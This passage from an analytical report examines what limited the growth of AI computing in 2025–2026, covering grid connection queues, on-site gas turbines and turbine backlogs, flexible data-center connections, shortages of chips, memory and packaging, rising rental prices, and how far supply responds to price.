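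The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, aims to study most large loads within 90 days under a new process that FERC approved in January 2026. In December 2025, FERC ordered clearer rules in PJM for data centers built beside power plants. Building there doesn't always avoid the wait for new lines. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid to serve such a data center until the upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable are in service.

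These reforms can shorten the studies, which take months, but they can't speed up delivering a transformer or building a long line, which take years. They help most where the grid has spare capacity and paperwork is the only obstacle.

Politics can also make the wait longer. In August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data-center connections while the state audited the queue. ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero notices it had planned to send on August 7, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). It aimed to finish the audit by December, as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports. In September the board of Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data-center industry, voted to pause new applications.

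While the audit was under way, the Texas utility commission adopted its new standards for large loads. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power. The extra time will help developers whose projects are real but delayed. But Powell and colleagues list the lack of non-refundable deposits as one reason developers file so many speculative requests, so Texas may have made its queue harder to clear.

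## Getting power without waiting for the grid

A company that can't wait years for a grid connection can generate its own electricity or accept a connection that requires it to draw less power when the grid is under strain. According to Quartz, the International Energy Agency reported in April 2026 that slow connections were leading developers to plan many data centers with on-site gas generators, mostly in the United States. But generator manufacturers have long backlogs, so developers that avoid the wait for the grid often have to wait for equipment.

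### Ways to generate power on site

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a shaft that drives a generator. The largest produce several hundred megawatts (MW) each. Developers usually build them into combined-cycle plants, where the hot exhaust also boils water to drive a steam turbine. Smaller turbines, some of them adapted from aircraft engines, produce about 5 to 60 MW, and some arrive on trailers. Piston engines resemble very large truck engines and produce 2 to 20 MW. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity chemically, without burning it. Solar farms with batteries need no fuel, but designs for data centers usually add gas generators for long cloudy spells.

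| Option | Wait for a new order | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | About four to five years | $2,100–2,300 per kW | Full order books |
| Small industrial turbines | One to three years, up to five from some makers | $1,500–1,800 per kW | Order books filling up |
| Aircraft-derived turbines | One and a half to three years | $1,700–2,000 per kW | Few engines, high fuel use |
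| Piston engines | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 per kW | Many machines to maintain, air pollution |
| Fuel cells | A few months | $3,000–4,000 per kW | Price, small factories |
| Solar with batteries and gas backup | About two years to build | 9–11 cents per kWh | Land |

The cost of a large plant comes from developers' filings in PJM, cited in *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026). For smaller gas equipment, the table uses rough ranges from SemiAnalysis's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (December 2025). Some waits have probably grown since then. In September 2026 the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries said its small and mid-size turbines were booked about five years ahead, according to 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

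New suppliers can shorten the wait a little. In December 2025 the data-center developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, a company developing a passenger jet. The turbines total 1.21 GW and cost about $1.25 billion, or roughly $1,030 per kilowatt before installation. Boom planned its first deliveries for 2027. Fuel cells can be delivered sooner, but Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centers, planned to reach an output of only 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

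The solar estimate comes from *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (Baranko et al., 2024), which modeled data centers with no grid connection. Electricity cost 9.3 cents per kilowatt-hour from a system that got 44% of its energy from the sun and 10.9 cents from one that got 90%, compared with 8.6 cents from large gas turbines. Congress sped up the end of renewable energy tax credits in July 2025 (S&P Global), so solar may now cost more, unless cheaper batteries have made up the difference.

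A site without a grid connection also has to buy its own spare machines, while on the grid thousands of customers share the spare plants. Suppose a site needs 1,000 MW at all times, even when one machine fails. With 500-MW turbines, it has to buy three. That is 50% more capacity than it uses, and it raises the cost from $2,200 to $3,300 per kilowatt of demand. With 50-MW turbines, it needs 21, which is only 5% more capacity than it uses, though a cautious operator would add a few.

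Eisaku Ito, the chief executive of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, expects the cost of going off-grid to push data centers back to utilities (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). Ito has a commercial reason to say so, because utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of the company's turbine orders in 2024 and 2025. But the number of spare machines an off-grid site needs supports his prediction, at least for data centers that could get a grid connection within a few years. Some developers plan to use on-site generators only until the connection arrives and then keep them as backup.

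### The order books for large turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are the three main makers of large gas turbines. GE Vernova's backlog, which includes both firm orders and slot reservations (places held in the factory schedule), rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. By July 2026 it had reached 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). In 2025, GE Vernova planned to reach a production rate of 20 GW a year by the second half of 2026. At that rate, the backlog would take nearly six years to build.

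In October GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that new orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). The company still expected a backlog of at least 130 GW by the end of the year (ServerNews, 2026, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*). The backlog would grow by about 14 GW in the second half of 2026, after growing by 33 GW in the first. Demand may be weakening, or buyers may be reluctant to commit money to turbines that arrive in 2031. In either case the backlog was still growing, so the slowdown freed no turbines for 2027.

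Mitsubishi's backlog of large gas turbines was 35 GW in August 2026 (Penrod 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). A month later, Takao Tsukui, who heads the company's American business, said that slots for 2029 and 2030 were tight and that contract prices had risen about 20% in a year, which he attributed to labor, materials, the supply chain and interest rates. Mitsubishi plans to double its large-turbine capacity from its fiscal 2024 level by fiscal 2030.

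Siemens Energy made a record profit of €4.1 billion in its 2026 fiscal year (Dobler, 2026, *Siemens Energy verdient im Rekordjahr 4,1 Milliarden Euro*). Its free cash flow before tax nearly doubled to €8.8 billion, and it announced up to €9 billion in additional share buybacks (Windkraft-Journal, 2026, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*). Siemens Energy, like SK Hynix, could therefore afford to spend much more on factories than it has chosen to.

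Turbine makers have good reason to be cautious about expanding. American orders surged around 2000 and then collapsed, leaving factories with too little work for years. Expansion is also slow because only a few foundries can make the blades for the hottest part of a large turbine. These blades have internal cooling channels, and foundries cast many of them as single crystals of metal so that they don't deform in the heat. Jet engine makers need the same foundries.

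GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. In late 2025 it had planned to raise output by 20%, from 20 GW a year to 24 GW, by 2028. If the price rise had caused the whole expansion, the supply elasticity would be 0.4 over about two years. The true elasticity is smaller because the company made the plan before most of the price rise, and over six months the elasticity is close to zero.

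### What expensive power adds to a chip-hour

An AI chip and its share of the building's other equipment draw about 2 kilowatts, so

power cost per chip-hour = 2 kW × price per kilowatt-hour

A large industrial customer in the United States pays around 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Liu and Mays cite a value of $2,100–6,000 for the computing that one megawatt-hour supports, which is at least $4.20 per chip-hour at 2 kilowatts per chip. A more cautious assumption is that the chip rents for $3 an hour.

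| Price per kWh | Power cost per chip-hour | Share of the $3 rental price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | $0.16 | 5% |
| 16 cents | $0.32 | 11% |
| 32 cents | $0.64 | 21% |

Power at four times the grid price therefore adds 48 cents to each chip-hour. If the chip, the building and the staff cost $2 an hour, the owner can pay up to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, about six times the grid price, before losing money. An owner who has already bought the chips but has no power for them can pay up to $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, because leaving the chips idle would not recover the money spent on them.

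A one-gigawatt site holds about half a million chips, which bring in about $13 billion in a year of full use at $3 per chip-hour. Paying 32 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 adds $2.1 billion to that year's electricity bill. A company that expects to rent out or use all its chips will pay this extra amount to start a year earlier, and will also pay far more for a turbine than a utility normally would.

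A factory delivering a turbine in 2027 has to order the castings and plan the assembly well before then, so a high bid can't add a turbine to the schedule at short notice. A high bidder can, however, persuade a utility to sell its slot, or a rental company to move its mobile generators from an oil field to a data center. The pool for such deals is fairly large, because data-center operators made up only about 20% of GE Vernova's customers for gas generation equipment in late 2026. But utilities want many of their turbines partly to serve data centers. If an AI company buys one of those slots, some of the power it gains would otherwise have reached another AI company through the grid.

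Buyers can also turn to other manufacturers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility had overtaken Siemens Energy in American gas turbine orders by autumn 2026, according to ServerNews. This adds to supply, but only as fast as Doosan can build turbines.

### A capacity market with a fixed amount of equipment

Liu and Mays examine the same problem with a model of two neighboring electricity markets. They based one on PJM and the other on a version of New York's grid that is short of power plants. In each market, developers decide how much generation to build and data centers decide how much demand to bring. Both markets buy turbines and transformers from the same supply chain, which can deliver only a fixed total:

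new plants in PJM + new plants in New York ≤ K × (1 − σ)

K is 8,311 MW, and σ is the severity of the shortage, from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.5, the two markets together can get equipment for only 4,156 MW.

When the limit binds, each megawatt of equipment is worth more than it costs to build. Economists call the difference a scarcity rent. If developers are free to build and the price can rise, they build until

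capacity price = cost of building a plant + scarcity rent

Liu and Mays then compare two ways of setting prices. One follows the markets' actual rules, including PJM's price cap. The other bases prices on the estimated harm from blackouts, which lets prices go much higher. The table shows the results at σ = 0.5.

| | Actual pricing rules | Prices based on blackout harm |
|---|---|---|
| PJM price per MW-month | $8,250 | $15,488 |
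| New plants in PJM | 3,953 MW | 4,156 MW |
| New plants in New York | 203 MW | 0 |
| New plants in total | 4,156 MW | 4,156 MW |
| New data-center demand in PJM | 3,590 MW | 2,372 MW |

The price in PJM is 88% higher under the second rule, but total new generation is exactly the same. The higher price moves 203 MW of equipment from New York to PJM and discourages about a third of PJM's new data centers. Blackouts become less likely because fewer data centers compete for scarce power.

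The model also includes a scenario in which data centers must bring their own generation. In a moderate shortage, this rule changes only who owns the plants, since data centers buy the same turbines that power companies would have bought. In a severe shortage (σ = 0.9), it cuts new data-center demand in PJM to 831 MW, because the data centers can't get equipment for more. New York then loses its 203 MW of new plants.

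All this depends on the fixed limit, which Liu and Mays assume. They set K equal to a recent shortfall in PJM's capacity auctions, not to the output of turbine factories, and they note that letting equipment supply grow with price would be a natural extension. The model therefore shows how prices can behave if equipment supply is fixed, but not whether it is. Judging by the order books, a fixed limit is a reasonable approximation for large turbines until about 2028 and a poor one for the early 2030s.

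### Flexible connections

Power plants and lines must be large enough for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as hot summer afternoons and very cold mornings. Much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data center with a flexible connection agrees to cut its draw during peak hours, so it can use the spare capacity at other times without raising the peak.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could fit in this way. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new load to each region and assumed it would have to shrink whenever total demand exceeded the region's past summer or winter peak. They then increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would otherwise have used.

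| Share of energy cut | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | about 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | about 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | about 366 |

A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but it is spread over about 85 hours because the load has to shrink only partly in most of them. The 76 GW is more than twice the 31 GW that American data centers needed in 2025, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported by 凤凰网. It would be enough to power about 38 million AI chips.

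This estimate probably overstates what the grid could accept soon. Norris and colleagues left out the limits of individual transmission lines, so a region may have spare power that can't reach the data center. They also assumed that the capacity available at the yearly peak is available all year, but operators take plants offline for repairs in spring and autumn, when demand is low. If homes and factories use more electricity, they will use some of the spare capacity. The data center also still has to wait for a substation and a transformer.

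AI companies may also be unwilling to cut their power use when the grid is busiest, because users often want answers during those hours and pausing a training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. A company can instead switch to any batteries or backup generators it has, though its air permit may limit how many hours the generators can run.

Accepting occasional power cuts costs a data center little compared with waiting for power. Liu and Mays use a design in which 80% of the data center's power is guaranteed and the rest can be cut for 7 to 35 hours a year. Giving up that 20% for 35 hours, at the top value of $6,000 per megawatt-hour, costs $42,000 a year for each megawatt the site draws. A megawatt that runs for one additional year supports computing worth at least $18 million.

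Early trials suggest that the cuts are technically feasible. *AI data centres as grid-interactive assets* (Colangelo et al., 2026) describes a 2025 trial in Phoenix in which software from Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. In August 2025, Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are strained. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires large new loads to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

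A cluster of 256 chips is tiny, however, and a grid operator has to be sure that a gigawatt of data centers will respond on the worst day of the year. Liu and Mays found that PJM's existing penalties would not ensure this. A data center that overstated its flexibility would save at least $99,000 a year for each megawatt it misreported, while its expected penalty would be $1,188. The expected penalty is low because PJM expects it to apply for only about half an hour a year. Data centers have other reasons to be honest, including their own need for a reliable grid, but grid operators would probably want meters and tests as well.

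If the enforcement works, flexible connections are one of the few ways to get more power in the short run without taking equipment from someone else. In the model, with the same number of turbines, letting data centers in PJM count as 20% flexible raises their new demand by 282 MW and lowers the capacity the grid has to hold for them by 492 MW.

### From start of work to first power

The best-known example is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI moved into a former appliance factory in spring 2024, so it didn't have to construct a building. The local utility could supply only about 8 MW at first, but the 100,000 chips needed around 150 MW. xAI brought in mobile gas generators, and Musk announced in early September that the cluster was running, 122 days after work began. A new substation gave the site 150 MW of grid power in May 2025, about a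 year after work began.

| Site | Work began | First large block running | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | May 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months |
| OpenAI and Oracle's site, Abilene, Texas | June 2024 | September 2025 | 15 months |

Crusoe built the Abilene site for Oracle and OpenAI on undeveloped land. Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025, and the first two buildings were in use by September. Another developer, Lancium, had announced plans for an energy-intensive computing campus there in 2021, so the fifteen months don't include all the preparation. The site also has its own gas power plant, with a planned capacity of about 360 MW.

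xAI tried to repeat its fast start at a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, where it bought a warehouse in March 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI had installed about 200 MW of cooling there within six months. For power, xAI placed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former power plant.

This doesn't mean the whole industry could get power in four months. xAI rented existing generators when few AI companies wanted them. By 2026 many more did, and a rental company can send each generator to only one site at a time.

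xAI also started its turbines in Memphis before it had an air permit, on the view that temporary machines didn't need one. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and residents of nearby neighborhoods objected. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines at the site, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. The county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, some ten months after the cluster began running.

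In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule generally requiring permits for such turbines, even portable ones. ServerNews reported that by late 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, was facing a possible $6.1 million fine over its data-center construction in Mississippi and a new legal dispute over its turbines. A developer that waits for its permit would add months to a schedule like Colossus's.

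## Which link is scarcest, and how far total supply responds to price

In 2026 AI companies were short of logic wafers, memory, packaging and power, but the shortages had started at different times. Epoch AI estimated how much of each chip component the four largest designers of AI chips used, and found that packaging was the main limit on chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the main limit during 2025, and Epoch AI expected advanced logic to become a more serious limit as the next generation of chips moved to 3-nanometer processes.

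### How Epoch AI estimates the designers' shares

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers or memory stacks they use, so Epoch AI works backward from their sales. It estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold each quarter, adds chips they had made but not yet sold, and converts the total into components. For logic, the conversion is

wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

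Suppose a wafer has room for the dies of 30 processors, 70% of the dies work, and 97% of the packages work. Each wafer then gives about 20 finished processors, and a million processors require about 49,000 wafers.

Epoch AI estimates the total supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price. TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity, so world output was about 445,000 wafers. For packaging, Epoch AI interpolates between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity. It measures memory supply in dollars because memory makers rarely publish volumes.

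The table gives the four designers' combined share of two components.

| Quarter | Advanced packaging | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Over all of 2025, they used about 87% of the packaging, 90% of the memory and 10% of the advanced logic. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on different assumptions about timing and unsold stock, was 12% for logic and above 90% for both packaging and memory. The estimates also agree fairly well with other analysts' figures. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000.

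A high share doesn't prove that a component is scarce. Almost nobody except AI chip designers buys HBM, so their share would be high even if HBM were plentiful. The packaging figures are more informative because they compare the designers' use with the capacity of TSMC's lines. Their share of capacity fell from 99% to 83% in one quarter as TSMC expanded. The remaining 17% was not all spare, because it includes packaging for other AI chips and any errors in the estimates.

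The better evidence of a memory shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025. The 97% figure for the last quarter is also less certain than the yearly one, because it depends on how much memory Nvidia was stockpiling, which Epoch AI has to infer from the company's accounts.

Export controls account for part of the rise in the memory share. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American restrictions took effect. Once those customers could no longer buy, more of the supply went to American designers, whose needs were also growing quickly. Nvidia's use of HBM rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market only doubled.

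### Why a small share made logic the softer limit

Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most advanced logic wafers in 2025, so AI companies could get more by outbidding those buyers. The supply available to AI is whatever other buyers leave, which gives

elasticity of supply to AI = e ÷ s + d × (1 − s) ÷ s

Here *e* is the elasticity of total supply, *s* is AI's share of that supply, and *d* is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Suppose total supply is fixed (*e* = 0) and *d* = 0.2.

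| AI's share of supply | Elasticity of supply to AI |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 86% | 0.03 |

With total wafer output fixed, a 10% higher price brings AI companies about 15% more wafers when their share is 12%, but only 0.3% more when it is 86%. The shares in the bottom two rows of the table are Chiam and colleagues' estimates of AI's part of N3 output in 2026 and 2027. They cover a narrower set of wafers than the 12% figure and include the CPUs and network chips in AI data centers, so the real decline in elasticity is less steep than the table suggests. TSMC also rations wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder, so the formula describes the room for reallocation better than it describes an actual market.

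Epoch AI's component estimates end in 2025. For 2026, Chiam and colleagues and TSMC provide the evidence that logic had become the main limit. But it is hard to name a single scarcest component for late 2026. In July, Wei said that packaging was holding back TSMC's customers, and in October SK Hynix reported demand for more than twice the memory it could supply.

This near-tie results partly from planning. TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match its wafer output, and cloud companies order chips to match the buildings they expect to have. Since every supplier tries not to build more than the others can use, several components can run short together.

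### Power or chips?

In an interview in late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. But less than three months later, in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei told investors that he had asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They replied that they had started working on it five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

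The cloud companies had a good reason to tell Wei this, because a supplier that is rationing wafers is unlikely to favor a customer whose chips will sit in a warehouse. Nadella also had a motive, since a shortage of buildings is a more comfortable explanation for slow growth than weak demand.

TSMC checked its customers' claims itself. In January Wei said the company had also looked at supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far. By October it had sent a team to check power and construction progress at American data centers. Wei said the findings were good and the cloud companies were well prepared, according to 张. TSMC also said that demand would exceed its supply even after allowing for customers' power and finances, and that supply would be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean news article *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자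 우려 반박*.

This is better evidence than the January conversation, but it comes from a company defending record spending on a day when Asian chip shares were falling. Site visits are also more useful for predicting supply over the next year or so than in 2029, because an inspector can see whether a substation is nearly finished but not whether a utility will get permission for a line it hasn't started.

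Nadella and the cloud companies could both have been right, because each company needs its own chips and power in the same place. Here is an invented case with two companies.

| | Chips delivered | Chips it can power | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 600,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Company B | 400,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

Between them, the companies have exactly enough power for their chips, yet 100,000 chips are idle. Company A is short of power and Company B is short of chips. In general,

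total running = sum of min(chips, power) for each company ≤ min(total chips, total power)

The gap shrinks if companies trade. Company A could sell its spare chips to Company B or rent space in Company B's buildings. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. But many deals take months because a building's cooling and wiring have to suit the chips. Some owners would also rather keep chips idle than hand them to a competitor.

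The same mismatch occurs between regions. A developer with a site near a high-capacity transmission line in Texas may be waiting for chips, while one in Northern Virginia faces a wait of years for a grid connection.

Chips seem to have limited the largest cloud companies more than power did in 2026, and CNAS found the same for most companies. Power was still the main limit for developers without a prepared site, and it may become the main limit again for the big companies as their plans grow. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI.

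### How fast the installed stock is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months.

A later figure for growth is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 New York Times article that cites Epoch AI for a world total of about 20 million AI chips, expected to double roughly every nine months. Growth may have been expected to slow, or the figure may refer to the number of chips, which grows more slowly than computing power because each generation is faster.

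The largest individual sites are growing at a similar pace. The computing capacity of the record-holding data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Those rates mean 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites has risen by roughly 40% a year. Better chips therefore ease the power shortage somewhat, but they must come from the same crowded fabs.

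Companies ordered most of this new supply years earlier, so the growth doesn't show that supply responds readily to price. Wei said in January that customers now have to start working with TSMC at least two to three years ahead. TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and much of the 2025 spending won't produce wafers until 2027.

### Rental prices of older chips

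The hourly rental price of an AI chip normally falls as the chip ages, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. But in March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They had asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster, and all of them were sold out.

By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. That improvement alone would have lowered the hourly price of an existing chip by about 10% over those months, so the actual price was more than 40% higher than it would otherwise have been.

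The price rise also gives a rough estimate of the shortage. If buyers cut their use by 1% for every 1% rise in price, demand at the old price would have been about 30% above supply. If they cut it by only 0.5%, the gap would have been about 14%. A modest shortage can therefore cause a large price rise when buyers have few alternatives.

Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 also points to scarcity. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second site. If the full amount went to Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. The actual price is lower because the deal includes part of the second site, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

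But hourly prices cover only a small part of the market. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They use much of it themselves or rent it out under long contracts. Only the rest is rented by the hour, so a few large customers can move the hourly price a long way. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the 2026 rise.

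Rents also can't show whether chips or power were scarcer, because a shortage of either reduces the number of running chips that companies can offer. It would help to compare the price of a new, uninstalled chip with the price of an empty powered building. If power were the main limit, owners would sell spare chips cheaply, and empty powered buildings would be expensive.

### How each link would respond to a surprise

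Suppose that demand for AI computing jumps unexpectedly at the start of 2027, pushing rental prices 50% above what suppliers had planned for, and that suppliers expect the higher price to last. The table gives this report's rough estimates of how much extra each link would then provide, based on the lead times and responses described in earlier sections and a good deal of judgment. Each percentage is the increase over what suppliers had already planned for that date.

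| Link | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers for AI | 0% | 3–8% | 8–15% | 30–60% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 0% | 3–10% | 8–20% | 30–60% |
| Advanced packaging | 0–2% | 10–20% | 30–50% | 70–100% |
| Power from grid connections | 0% | 1–3% | 3–10% | 15–35% |
| Power from on-site generation | 1–3% | 5–10% | 10–25% | 25–50% |
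| **New AI chips starting to run** | **0–2%** | **1–4%** | **5–12%** | **25–50%** |

A logic wafer spends three to four months in the fab, so TSMC has already started any wafer it will finish within the next three months. After a year, AI companies get slightly more wafers, some because TSMC runs its lines harder and some from phone makers. Moving a quarter of the remaining N3 wafers to AI would add only about 4% in 2027. A new fab beside an existing one might just be starting production after two years, and could be close to full output after four if ASML has delivered enough machines.

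**Memory.** HBM takes up about a quarter of DRAM wafers, so moving 2% of all DRAM wafers to it would raise HBM output by about 8%. Makers can do this within a year if they have the equipment to stack the extra dies and if buyers pay enough to make HBM more attractive than ordinary memory. SK Hynix plans to have buildings ready for machines to be installed later, which should help raise output in the second year. Larger increases have to wait for plants that nobody has ordered yet.

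Packaging is the most responsive of the chip components. TSMC raised its packaging target for the end of 2026 by about 18%, and new equipment takes around eight months to arrive. Capacity can grow a lot in two years, but companies won't add it unless they expect to have wafers and memory to package.

**Grid connections.** Both power rows show percentages of all the new power planned for AI data centers, so they can be added together. Hardly anyone can connect a new site within a year. The small early gains come from flexible connections and sites that already have a substation. Transformers ordered at the time of the price jump arrive two to three years later, and major new lines take longer than the period the table covers.

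**On-site generation.** Developers can rent a few mobile generators almost immediately. Fuel cells and some piston engines arrive within the first two years, followed by more of the smaller turbines. Large turbines ordered in early 2027 would mostly arrive after 2030. Any gain before then would come partly from equipment that utilities had wanted for the grid.

The supply of running chips (last row) responds about as little as the least responsive component, but with a lag, because a chip takes several months to get from the fab into a working machine. In the first three months, almost all of the response comes from owners installing delivered chips faster, which they can do only once.

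Dividing the last row by the 50% price rise gives a supply elasticity of 0.02–0.08 after one year, 0.1–0.24 after two and 0.5–1 after four. The installed stock responds even less at first. If the stock triples in a year, new chips make up two-thirds of it by the end, so adding 1–2% more new chips over that year would make the stock only about 1% larger than planned.

Economists sometimes assume that supply responds much more to price. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a supply elasticity of 1 for computing in a model of AI and employment, and also tests 0.25 and 4. All three values are assumed rather than measured. The model has no construction delay, so at an elasticity of 1 a 50% higher price brings 50% more computing at once. Even 0.25 is about what the table implies after two years. The immediate response matters less for the paper's purpose, because most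 of its results are for 15 years ahead. In one experiment with the model, computing becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new project takes 25% less of a founder's effort. Together, these changes raise consumption after 15 years by 5.7% when the elasticity is 0.25 and by 8.0% when it is 4.

### What could upset these estimates

The estimates assume that demand stays high. If demand fell in 2028, suppliers would delay or cancel the factories that account for most of the four-year response. In the short run, though, computing would be easier to get, because customers would give up wafers and memory they had reserved, and the remaining buyers could buy them without waiting for new capacity.

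Investors were already worried about this in October 2026. 박 reports that chip shares fell across Asia on the day of TSMC's call, amid appeals to slow AI development and doubts about how companies would pay for their data centers. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But in August it concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but told investors in July that he wasn't sure whether demand would dip before then.

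Export controls can change the supply available to American companies within a quarter, as they did for HBM in early 2025. They can also waste components. When the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia was left with an estimated 600,000–700,000 H20s that had already used up logic, memory and packaging. Looser controls would reduce the supply available to American companies, since Chinese buyers would compete for the same components. American licensing policy for the H200 is meant to prevent this by requiring evidence that exports won't reduce the capacity available to customers in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

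A major earthquake in Taiwan could ruin wafers that had been in production for months and knock lithography machines out of alignment. New fabs won't spread this risk quickly. As of October, TSMC planned to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad.

A war or blockade would be far worse, because Samsung and Intel would need years to replace TSMC's capacity. A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. When an analyst asked Wei in January whether data centers would have enough electricity, he said he worried about Taiwan's supply first. Chips already shipped would keep running, but once the chips still in the supply chain had been installed, the world's stock of AI computing would almost stop growing instead of tripling in a year.

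## When fixed hardware caps an earlier idea

Suppose researchers find an algorithmic idea in month 6 instead of month 12, a head start of six months. The realized advance is how many months earlier the resulting capability arrives. If the amount of hardware at each date is fixed, the realized advance can be anywhere from zero to six months.

Treating hardware as fixed is a reasonable starting point, because a 50% price increase expands the installed stock by only about 1% after a year. The biggest buyers, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, also preorder Nvidia's chips years ahead, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026). Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that the head of a cloud company said in April 2026 that all the power available through the end of the year was already taken. So researchers who make a discovery in month 6 have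 to use hardware that was ordered before then.

### Ideas that need a minimum amount of hardware

Some ideas are useless below a certain scale. A new training method might beat the old one only in very large runs, or a new kind of model might need more memory per chip than current processors have. The capability then arrives at the later of two dates:

arrival = max(date the idea is ready, date the hardware suffices)

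| Hardware suffices | Arrival if the idea comes in month 12 | Arrival if the idea comes in month 6 | Realized advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 14 | Month 14 | Month 14 | 0 months |
| Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 6 | 6 months |

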